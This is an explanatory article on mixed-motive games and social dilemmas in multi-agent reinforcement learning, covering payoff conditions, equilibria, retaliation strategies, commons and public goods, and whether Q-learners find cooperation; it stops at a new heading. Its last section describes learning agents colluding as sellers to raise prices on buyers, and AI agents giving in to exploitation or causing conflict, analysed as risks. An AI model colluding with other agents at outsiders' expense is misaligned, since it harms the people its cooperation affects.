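# Mixed-motive games in reinforcement learning and why they are hard to make safe

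## What a mixed-motive game is

A mixed-motive game is a situation in which several decision-makers affect one another's results and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Game theorists have studied these games since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with people, firms and states in mind. Computer scientists began studying them when they started training several learning programs ("agents") in one environment, each with its own reward.

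A simple mixed-motive game is a simulated orchard where a dozen agents collect apples. They compete for each apple because only one agent can have it. But new apples grow only near unpicked ones, and a patch stripped bare stays bare, so all the agents need the stock to last. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built this orchard in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* as a model of fisheries, pastures and groundwater. They point out that one clever agent cannot save the orchard. An agent that holds back gets nothing for its restraint and still bears its share of the damage the others do. This is also why such agents are hard to make safe, in the rough sense that they neither ruin the group's prospects nor let partners take advantage of them.

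### Between common interest and pure conflict

The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *A Reorientation of Game Theory*, part of a book first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) complained that the usual division into zero-sum and nonzero-sum games was lopsided. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Games at the opposite extreme, such as charades, had no proper name. In these, the players want exactly the same outcome and only have to work out how to reach it. Mixed-motive games are all the games between these two extremes.

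Schelling's example has Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they choose different stations and Moriarty wins it when they choose the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win by choosing the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure common interest. The game is mixed-motive if both win only by choosing the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty gains more at another, because they then need to coordinate but disagree about where to get off.

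Plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis, shows whether a two-player game is mixed-motive. In pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes down, and in pure common interest, they lie on a line that slopes up. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points that slopes each way. "Mixed" refers to what Schelling called "the ambivalence of his relation to the other player"; each player may be perfectly clear about what it wants.

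Games of pure common interest or pure conflict easily become mixed. A common-interest game gains a conflict if one partner can threaten to sabotage the joint effort unless the others pay, and a zero-sum game gains a shared interest if one adversary can offer the other compensation. This makes it more plausible that virtually all dealings between people are mixed-motive, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of a course on cooperation among AI agents, claims. The course also argues for concentrating on mixed-motive games because companies already have commercial incentives to make agents work well when everyone shares one goal.

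Mixed motives need not do much harm. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a football team whose players all want to win and also receive a bonus for each goal they score. A player may shoot when a pass would be better, but the bonus and the desire to win still mostly encourage the same play. Then the rival manager offers a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal. Each player can now profit from an action that loses the team the match. This is a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which temptation or fear draws each player towards a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. Most research on learning agents in mixed-motive games concerns social dilemmas.

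### Four payoffs, and two reasons to defect

The smallest social dilemmas have two players who each choose once, at the same time, between cooperating and defecting. To cooperate is to act so that the group does well if all do the same. To defect is to take a private advantage, or to protect oneself, at the group's cost. Four payoffs then describe the whole game:

- R, the reward each player gets when both cooperate
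- P, the punishment each gets when both defect
- T, the temptation payoff of a player who defects against a cooperator
- S, the "sucker" payoff of that cooperator

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when the payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P: both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.
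2. R > S: a cooperator does better with a cooperating partner than with a defecting one.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Without the third condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time. For example, if R is 3, S is 0 and the temptation payoff is 7, taking turns gives each player an average of 3.5 per round, more than the 3 they would get by cooperating.

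The matrices below show three named games with these properties. The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row, and the second goes to the player who chooses the column.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

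| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T minus R and fear as P minus S, and states that neither term refers to feelings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both differences are +1, so defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (greed) or defects (fear).

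In the Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is +1. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch something smaller alone. A hunter who is sure the other will cooperate does best to cooperate too, so only doubt about the partner makes defection attractive. In Chicken, greed is +1 and fear is −1. Two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A driver does best to keep going if the other will swerve, but to swerve if the other will not, because a crash is the worst outcome for both.

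So the three games need different solutions. A credible assurance that the partner will cooperate solves the Stag Hunt. It doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it makes matters worse in Chicken, where a player who is sure the partner will swerve does best by defecting.

### Stable outcomes and good outcomes

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, so this is not an equilibrium either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

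The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. It includes mutual cooperation at (3, 3) and the two lopsided outcomes, (4, 0) and (0, 4), where any change would leave the exploiter worse off. An outcome on the frontier can therefore be very unfair. Mutual defection, the game's only stable outcome, is also the only one off the frontier, since both players would gain by moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3).

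The other two games have several equilibria each. In the Stag Hunt, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable, and the difficulty is reaching the better one. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's economics prize, illustrates Chicken with two countries that dispute a territory. In two of the equilibria, exactly one country mobilises its army and takes the whole territory. In the third, each mobilises with some probability, and war sometimes breaks out. With the payoffs in the Chicken matrix above, each player in the third equilibrium defects half the time. They average 2 points each and crash in one round out of four.

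### From one learner to several

In reinforcement learning, a player, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions from its observations using a rule called a policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default, which means a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

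Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells and earns a reward of 1 on entering the last one. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the agent either earns the reward on its next step or stays where it is, so the cell's value V satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. The value of the first cell is about 0.86.

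A learning agent starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action. After every step, it nudges the estimate for the pair it just tried towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in the state it reached. If there are finitely many states and actions and the nudges shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates provably converge to the correct values.

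This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A Markov game replaces the single action with a joint action, made up of one action from each agent, and the single reward function with one for each agent. The states, the discount factor and the rule for how the environment changes stay the same. In most of the games relevant here, each agent also sees only part of the state, such as the patch of orchard around it. A Markov game is mixed-motive if it is neither a team game, in which all agents have the same reward function, nor an adversarial game, in which there are two agents and their rewards always sum to zero.

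The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to have each one run an ordinary single-agent method on its own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Such agents are called independent learners, and Du and colleagues trace the approach to a 1993 paper by Tan. Garrido-Merchán states when this is sound. If every other agent keeps to a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the learner faces a Markov decision process, and solving it yields the best response to those agents. If the other agents have a memory that the learner cannot see, the problem still has a standard single-agent form, with the memory as a hidden part of the state. But if the other agents are learning too, the rewards and transitions change while the learner is estimating them, and the convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies.

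Chicken shows the effect. Suppose two independent learners play the matrix above repeatedly, each cooperating 80% of the time at first. Cooperating earns each of them 2.6 on average and defecting earns 3.2, so both shift towards defection. If they shift until each cooperates only 20% of the time, cooperating earns 1.4 on average and defecting earns 0.8. What both learned about defecting is now wrong, because it was accurate only for how their partner played before.

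Leibo and colleagues accept, as a form of bounded rationality, that their agents do not reason about one another's learning. This is a fair starting point for studying what self-interested learners do together, but a much weaker basis for deciding how such agents should learn.

### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In the three matrices, cooperation is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas stretch over time, and that cooperation in them is a property of a whole course of behaviour and comes in degrees. Each player can also see some, but never all, of what the other is starting to do. In the orchard, an agent defects by harvesting in a certain way for hundreds of steps, rather than by taking any single step.

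Their solution keeps the four payoffs and changes what the rows and columns stand for. Take a two-player Markov game M and two sets of policies with no member in common, Πᶜ for cooperation and Πᴰ for defection. Pick a policy c from the first set and d from the second. Write V₁(x, y) for the discounted return that player 1 can expect, from a given starting state, when player 1 follows policy x and player 2 follows policy y. Then

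R = V₁(c, c), P = V₁(d, d), S = V₁(c, d), T = V₁(d, c).

The triple (M, Πᶜ, Πᴰ) is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these four numbers satisfy the four conditions given earlier.

The researcher has to decide which policies go in the cooperative set and which go in the defecting set. In Gathering, one of the games in the paper, players collect apples and can fire a beam that knocks a rival out for a while. The measure of defection is how often a policy fires the beam. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, policies above a higher threshold count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. Whether a game counts as a dilemma therefore depends partly on how the researcher measures defection. The label is also coarse, because two games can produce the same kind of matrix and still respond in opposite ways when the experimenter changes the conditions.

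The matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player gets by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. For the game to be a dilemma, a player must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when the player is exploited. A player must also get more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

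For example, suppose that each of five players can put 1 point into a pot, and that every point in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, whether or not that player contributed. If all five contribute, each ends with 2 − 1 = 1. If nobody does, each gets 0. A lone contributor ends with −0.6, which is worse than 0, so there is fear. A player who keeps the point while the other four contribute gets 1.6, which is better than 1, so there is also greed.

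Nobody can calculate such curves for a game with moving agents and regrowing apples, so Hughes and colleagues produced the policies by restricting what some agents could do. In their orchard game, they barred some agents from picking apples where few were left, which forced those agents to cooperate. In another game, they prevented some agents from doing the communal work. The resulting diagrams confirm that the incentives conflict between cooperating and defecting, but they don't show whether an unconstrained agent would ever learn to do either.

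Recent papers still use the inequalities. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the N-player version to nine test environments, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the two-player version to agents with unequal payoffs by giving each agent its own R, S, T and P. Other definitions sometimes classify games differently. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) requires that the group's total reward rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation. Some Stag Hunts fail that test. Suppose the smaller catch is worth 1 whatever the partner does, and both hunters are going after it. If one switches to the stag alone, that hunter gets nothing and the total falls from 2 to 1.

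*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) classifies any Markov game with a price of anarchy above 1 as a dilemma. The price of anarchy is usually the best total payoff the players could reach divided by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 6 divided by 2, or 3. A single number is convenient, but it can also exceed 1 when players merely fail to coordinate, so the inequalities are a better guide to whether motives conflict. For example, Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents always receive identical rewards and which has equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4. Its price of anarchy is at least 2.5, even though the agents' interests never conflict.

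### Taking too much and giving too little

Most sequential social dilemmas in the literature belong to one of two families. One is the common-pool resource, a shared stock that is hard to keep anyone from using and that overuse destroys. Whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Perolat and colleagues distinguish the stock from the flow that users harvest, which depends in size on the state of the stock. A user who takes one more unit keeps the whole gain, while everyone shares the loss of future flow equally. As long as the user's own share of that loss is smaller than the gain, the user benefits from taking more. A sole owner would bear the entire loss, so there would be no dilemma.

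A public good is a benefit open to all that exists only if some contribute to it. Hughes and colleagues built one game of each kind. Harvest is the orchard example from earlier. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if an agent leaves it to clear waste from the water supply. Each episode begins with the water too dirty for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no direct reward, so every agent would rather pick apples while another agent cleans.

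Agents cooperate in Harvest by leaving apples unpicked, but in Cleanup they have to clean the river, which they must first learn how to do. An agent that stands still for the whole episode does no harm in Harvest but is a free-rider in Cleanup, where there are no apples if every agent stands still.

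## Why self-interested agents defect

Training moves an agent's policy towards whatever earns that agent more reward. In the one-shot games above, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out that direction. Longer games are harder to analyse because an agent's actions now can change what its partners do later and, in a commons, how much of the resource is left.

### Following the slope in a one-shot game

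Suppose the first agent cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q. The first agent's expected payoff is then

V₁ = pqR + p(1 − q)S + (1 − p)qT + (1 − p)(1 − q)P.

A gradient learner changes its policy in small steps, always in the direction that raises its expected payoff. The first agent can change only p, so what matters is the slope of V₁ in p for a given q:

slope = −[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)].

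The slope is the negative of a weighted average of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S), and the weight on greed increases with q, the probability that the partner cooperates. With the payoffs from the three matrices, the slope is −1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2q − 1 in the Stag Hunt and 1 − 2q in Chicken.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by cooperating less, whatever its partner does. The payoff formula simplifies to V₁ = 1 − p + 3q, so an agent's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1 point and its partner's cooperation raises it by 3, but the agent's training adjusts only p. Two agents that start out cooperating 99% of the time therefore end up never cooperating, and their payoffs fall from almost 3 to 1.

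In the Stag Hunt, the slope is positive if the partner cooperates more than half the time and negative if it cooperates less. When both agents learn at the same speed, the result depends on whether p + q starts above or below 1. If p starts at 0.9 and q at 0.3, p first drops to about 0.85 while q climbs quickly. Once q passes 0.5, both rise until the agents always cooperate. If q starts at 0.05 instead, both agents end up always defecting.

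In Chicken, by contrast, an agent learns to defect against a cooperative partner and to cooperate (swerve) with a defecting one. If both agents start with exactly the same probability of cooperating and take small enough steps, they approach the equilibrium in which each cooperates half the time. But any difference between them grows, so the agent that starts slightly more cooperative ends up being exploited. It always swerves and gets a payoff of 1, while the other never swerves and gets 4.

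In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) proved that when two gradient learners have two actions each, either their action probabilities settle at a Nash equilibrium, or the probabilities circle forever and the average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium. Circling can't happen in symmetric games like these three. Since mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, gradient learners reach it from every starting point. The proof assumes that each agent knows the payoffs and its partner's exact probabilities. Most learners have less information than that, but since agents that have it still defect, better information about the partner would not make them cooperate.

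Repetition alone is not enough to prevent defection either. The agents in this analysis play the same game repeatedly, but each policy is a single probability, so an agent can't respond to a defection by defecting, as it could if its policy had memory.

### The threat of retaliation

Grim trigger is perhaps the simplest such policy. An agent that follows it cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma follow it. An agent that keeps cooperating receives R in every round, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). An agent that defects receives T once and P in every round after that, for a total of T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

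R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. If γ is 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5. If γ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting is worth 4.25, so the threat doesn't deter defection.

The threshold of 1/3 is easy to meet when retaliation is quick, but harder when it is slow. The discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round, and at 1/3 the agents expect to play only one and a half rounds in total. But a round here means the time it takes for retaliation to arrive, which may be many steps in a sequential dilemma. The default γ of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used compounds to less than 1/3 over 110 steps. If a partner needs longer than that to notice a defection and respond, even these fairly patient agents would gain by defecting.

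The threat of punishment is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the classic source for this argument. Sufficiently patient players can sustain an outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game by threatening to return to that equilibrium.

### The folk theorem

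The folk theorem gives a broader and less comforting result. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, define a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this value is 1, because a defecting partner can keep an agent from getting more than 1, and the agent can always get at least 1 by defecting. Suppose some average payoffs can be reached by mixing the outcomes of the one-shot game and give each player more than its reservation value. Then, if the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those payoffs.

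Mutual cooperation, at (3, 3), is one such outcome. Another is for one agent to cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, which gives them average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5, both above 1. If any departure from this pattern triggers permanent mutual defection, the exploited agent does better by keeping to the pattern, provided that γ is above about 0.77. So patience can make exploitation stable too, and the theorem cannot be used to choose among the many equilibria.

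Some punishments are harsher than a return to the one-shot equilibrium, and an agent might lose by carrying them out. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem in two-player games by having both players punish each other for a limited number of rounds and then return to the agreed behaviour. Larger groups may need a way to reward the punishers, and the theorem requires an extra condition on the payoffs to make such rewards possible.

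Always defecting remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are. If a partner will defect in every future round whatever happens, cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff from 1 to 0 in the current round and brings no later benefit. Greater patience adds other equilibria, sometimes abruptly. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below 1/2, but many others appear at exactly 1/2, including permanent cooperation.

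A known last round removes the incentive to cooperate in every round. Suppose both agents know they will play 100 rounds. In round 100 they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument holds only if the one-shot game has a single equilibrium. If it has several, the agents can agree to finish with a good equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and a bad one if not.

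The argument for defection in games with a fixed end also assumes that both players are certain about each other. If there is a small chance that the partner is a "crazy" type that will reward cooperation and punish defection, even a purely selfish player may want to keep up a reputation for being that type. This is one explanation for why people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end, but it brings back the problem of too many equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the right kind of craziness, even with an arbitrarily small probability, can reproduce any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an infinite game.

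Reinforcement learning fits this theory awkwardly. Researchers usually train agents in episodes of fixed length, which looks like a game with a known last round. Leibo and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps, but their agents chose each action from the current view of the map around them. That view had no clock, so the agents couldn't tell when the episode was about to end. They also couldn't remember past defections, so they could not have followed grim trigger unless the defection left some visible trace.

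### A shared stock

The best-known account of defection in a commons is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), which uses the example of herdsmen who share a pasture. Like the users of any common-pool resource, each herdsman keeps the whole gain from taking more but bears only a share of the loss. Each therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concludes that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

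This calculation leaves out how long each herdsman expects to use the pasture. One who expects to use it for decades loses more from its ruin than one who is leaving next month.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month five agents take their catch, and whatever they leave doubles before the next month, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so the agents can do this for ever. Each agent's discounted return is then 10/(1 − γ), where γ is the monthly discount factor.

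If the other four keep taking 10 tonnes, the fifth agent can grab the remaining 60. It then gets nothing in later months, because there are no fish left to breed. Grabbing pays if

60 > 10/(1 − γ), or γ < 5/6.

With N agents, each agent's sustainable share is 50/N tonnes. An agent that grabs everything gets this share plus the 50 tonnes that should have stayed in the lake, or N + 1 times its share in total. Grabbing is therefore better for the agent if the discount factor γ is below N/(N + 1). This threshold is 1/2 for a sole owner and about 0.91 for ten agents. With 100 agents, even a γ of 0.99 is slightly too low for restraint to be the better choice.

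An agent at or above the threshold has a reason to hold back even without any threat from the others, because it would lose out itself if the lake were emptied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperation needs policies with memory. But the threshold calculation assumes that the other agents hold back too.

Suppose the other four agents each take 20 tonnes, leaving 20. Each tonne the fifth agent left to breed would become two by next month, but all five agents would then compete for those two tonnes. An equal share would give the fifth agent 0.4 tonnes, which is less than the tonne it gave up, however little it discounts the future. When the others overharvest, its restraint doesn't protect the stock, so it does best to take its 20 tonnes now. All five agents emptying the lake is therefore an equilibrium, even if they are all very patient.

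At a γ of 0.9, sharing the lake is worth 100 tonnes to each agent and grabbing is worth 60, so greed is negative. If the others are emptying the lake, an agent gets 20 tonnes by joining in and 10 by sticking to its quota, so fear is positive, and the agents have the incentives of a Stag Hunt. At a γ of 0.8, sharing is worth only 50 tonnes, less than the 60 from grabbing, so greed is positive too and the agents have the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

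Even a little doubt about the others can make a patient agent defect. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, each month after the agent has taken its catch, each of the other four has a 2% chance of emptying the lake. The stock then has about a 92% chance of surviving the month. Multiplying this by 0.9 gives an effective discount factor of 0.83, just under the 5/6 threshold, so the agent should empty the lake before the others do.

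Hardin described the same two stages decades later in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. First, people who pursue their own interest gain an advantage over the "angels" who hold back. Then some of the angels see that they are losing out and start grabbing too. By then Hardin had also narrowed his claim to *unmanaged* commons, which he said inevitably end in ruin.

That qualification matters because many real commons have managers, often the users themselves. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom reports that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments overharvest, much as the theory predicts. But letting them talk reduces overharvesting and raises their joint payoffs, even though nothing binds them to what they say. Under standard theory, such talk should make no difference in a game where each player always does better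 by defecting. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world also challenge the assumption that governments always look after such resources better than users do.

The table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* includes clear boundaries around the resource and its group of users, rules that match what users take to what they contribute, a say for most users in changing the rules, and monitoring of both the resource and its users. Boundaries and monitoring relate directly to the arithmetic above. Boundaries stop N from growing, which limits how patient users must be to show restraint. Monitoring lets users respond when someone takes too much, before the stock is gone.

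Ostrom's evidence is about people, who can talk, make rules and appoint monitors. The agents in most simulated commons can do these things only if a researcher builds in the ability, so Hardin's unmanaged pasture describes their situation better. Language models managing a simulated fishery can at least talk to one another.

### A public good

Patience alone gives agents no reason to contribute to a public good that resets every round because, unlike a fishery's stock, such a good doesn't carry the effects of past behaviour into later rounds.

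If an organiser triples the contributions to the earlier five-player pot before sharing them equally, each unit returns 3 to the group but only 0.6 to the giver, who still loses 0.4 by giving it. If everyone gives one unit, each player has a net gain of 2, while a player who gives nothing when the other four give gains 2.4.

Greed and fear are therefore both 0.4, and the slope of a player's payoff with respect to its own probability of giving is −0.4 whatever the others do. Learners that follow this slope stop giving, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In general, if the organiser multiplies contributions by m and there are N players, the giver gets back m/N of each unit it contributes, so it gains from giving only if m is greater than N. With 100 players and contributions still tripled, the giver gets back 0.03 of a unit, although the group still receives 3.

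Grim trigger, in which everyone stops giving for ever after a single failure to give, can sustain giving in the repeated game if γ ≥ (2.4 − 2)/(2.4 − 0) = 1/6. In larger groups with the same tripling, the threshold rises, but never above 1/3. In theory, this condition is much easier to satisfy than the one in the fishery.

The threat of punishment is much clumsier in a large group. Players have to notice that one of many has failed to give, and they can punish that player only by no longer giving themselves, which hurts the other contributors just as much. In a group of 100, one lapse would end the public good for the 99 players who had contributed. An agent that sometimes acts at random, as most reinforcement learners do while they train, would soon set off the punishment by accident.

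### Whether learners find cooperation

Even if a game has a cooperative equilibrium, agents that learn by trial and error may not reach it or stay in it.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) studies this for Q-learners that remember only the previous round. Three symmetric policies can be equilibria in this setting: always defect, grim trigger, and Pavlov. Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. A defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so Pavlov is an equilibrium only if γ is above (T − R)/(R − P). This threshold is 1/2 here, compared with 1/3 for grim trigger, because a shorter punishment deters less.

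Bertrand and colleagues proved that learners can move from always defecting to Pavlov if their initial estimates are suitably optimistic. For example, suppose γ is 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and the learner's initial estimate for cooperating is 4 after mutual defection and 6 after mutual cooperation. Its estimates for defecting are slightly higher, so it starts by defecting. Permanent mutual defection is worth only 2.5, so the estimate for defecting falls. Once it drops below 4, the learner tries cooperating.

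At this stage the learner still defects after mutual cooperation, so play alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation then falls towards about 4.4. Once it drops below 6, the learner starts to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, and so plays the Pavlov strategy.

The proof relies on self-play, which here means both players act from the same table of estimates. When the learner first tries cooperating, its partner also cooperates in that round, so the learner earns 3. An agent that tried it alone would earn 0 and might conclude that cooperation was a mistake. Bertrand and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which separate learners cooperated most of the time, but they have no proof for that case. Exploration can also prevent cooperation. In their own experiments, learners that took the action they rated lower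 20% of the time never learned to cooperate.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, dropped the shared table and let two learners go on exploring indefinitely. Such learners never settle. They drift between policies, so the useful measure is how much of the time they spend cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer derived a rule of thumb by comparing how easily fluctuations push the learners out of Pavlov and out of mutual defection. When exploration is rare, the rule predicts that cooperation dominates if

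γ > [(T − R) + (P − S)]/(R − P).

This threshold is greed plus fear, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 2/2 = 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed, and more exploration raises it further. Learners should therefore spend most of their time defecting, even though Pavlov is an equilibrium for these payoffs at any γ above 1/2. Fear has no effect on whether Pavlov is an equilibrium, but it makes mutual defection harder to leave. If R is raised to 3.6 and P lowered to 0.4, cooperation should instead dominate once γ exceeds about 0.31, even if the learners act at random 10% of the time.

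Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule in simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. The rule scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would occur most of the time, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would occur most of the time. Grim trigger, the policy used in the textbook argument for cooperation, almost never appeared in the simulations.

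In a two-action matrix game, learners only have to choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a sequential dilemma they also have to learn how to carry out each policy, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. Leibo and colleagues compared two such games, Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, agents can collect apples peacefully while paying little attention to their rival, but to defect they must learn to aim a beam at it. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey, but hunting together takes coordination and is harder to learn than hunting alone. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, as one would expect if extra capacity helps mainly with the harder policy.

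In both games, more patient agents, meaning those with a higher discount factor, defected more. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because knocking out a rival earns no immediate reward and helps the agent only afterwards, when it has the apples to itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings an immediate gain and a later loss, so a patient agent has more reason to cooperate. When the gain also comes later, patience can make defection more attractive.

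## Why no policy is safe with every partner

Agents trained on their own reward tend to defect, but building agents that cooperate instead does not make them safe with every partner. Whether a cooperative agent is safe depends on its partner and on who else their cooperation affects. The same policy can do well with one partner, lose heavily to another, and help a third overcharge the public.

### Conflict, exploitation and collusion

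In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures in groups of AI agents by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether they have the same goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that we don't want. In a small test of miscoordination, they trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

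More precisely, they count as conflict any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is off the Pareto frontier. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

It doesn't cover one-sided exploitation, because the (4, 0) outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma is on the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues discuss coercion and extortion, but as kinds of conflict. Agent designers need to treat exploitation separately, because an agent can avoid a lot of conflict by always giving in. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) says that an agent that is robust against exploitation stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative, which an agent that always gives in doesn't do.

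Collusion is easiest to see in a market. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 for an item and can charge either 14 or 16. All 100 buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 16, each sells 50 items at a profit of 6 and earns 300. If both charge 14, each earns 200. If one charges 14 and the other charges 16, the cheaper seller earns 400 and the other earns nothing.

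| Sellers' profits | Charge 16 | Charge 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 16 | 300, 300 | 0, 400 |
| Charge 14 | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging 16. Mutual cooperation earns them 200 more in total than mutual defection, all of it from the buyers. The usual ways of sustaining cooperation work here too. For example, if the sellers meet repeatedly, grim trigger keeps the price at 16 as long as γ is at least (400 − 300)/(400 − 200) = 1/2.

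If only the sellers count as players, the low-price outcome is off the Pareto frontier, so the outcome a competition authority wants would look like conflict. If the buyers count too, it is on the frontier, because a higher price would make them worse off. Whether we want the sellers to cooperate therefore depends on the effect on people outside their game, which the sellers' payoffs don't measure. Divided by 100, these payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, except that P is 2 instead of 1. An agent that observes only its own rewards can't tell that there are buyers it could harm.

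### Guarantees from zero-sum games

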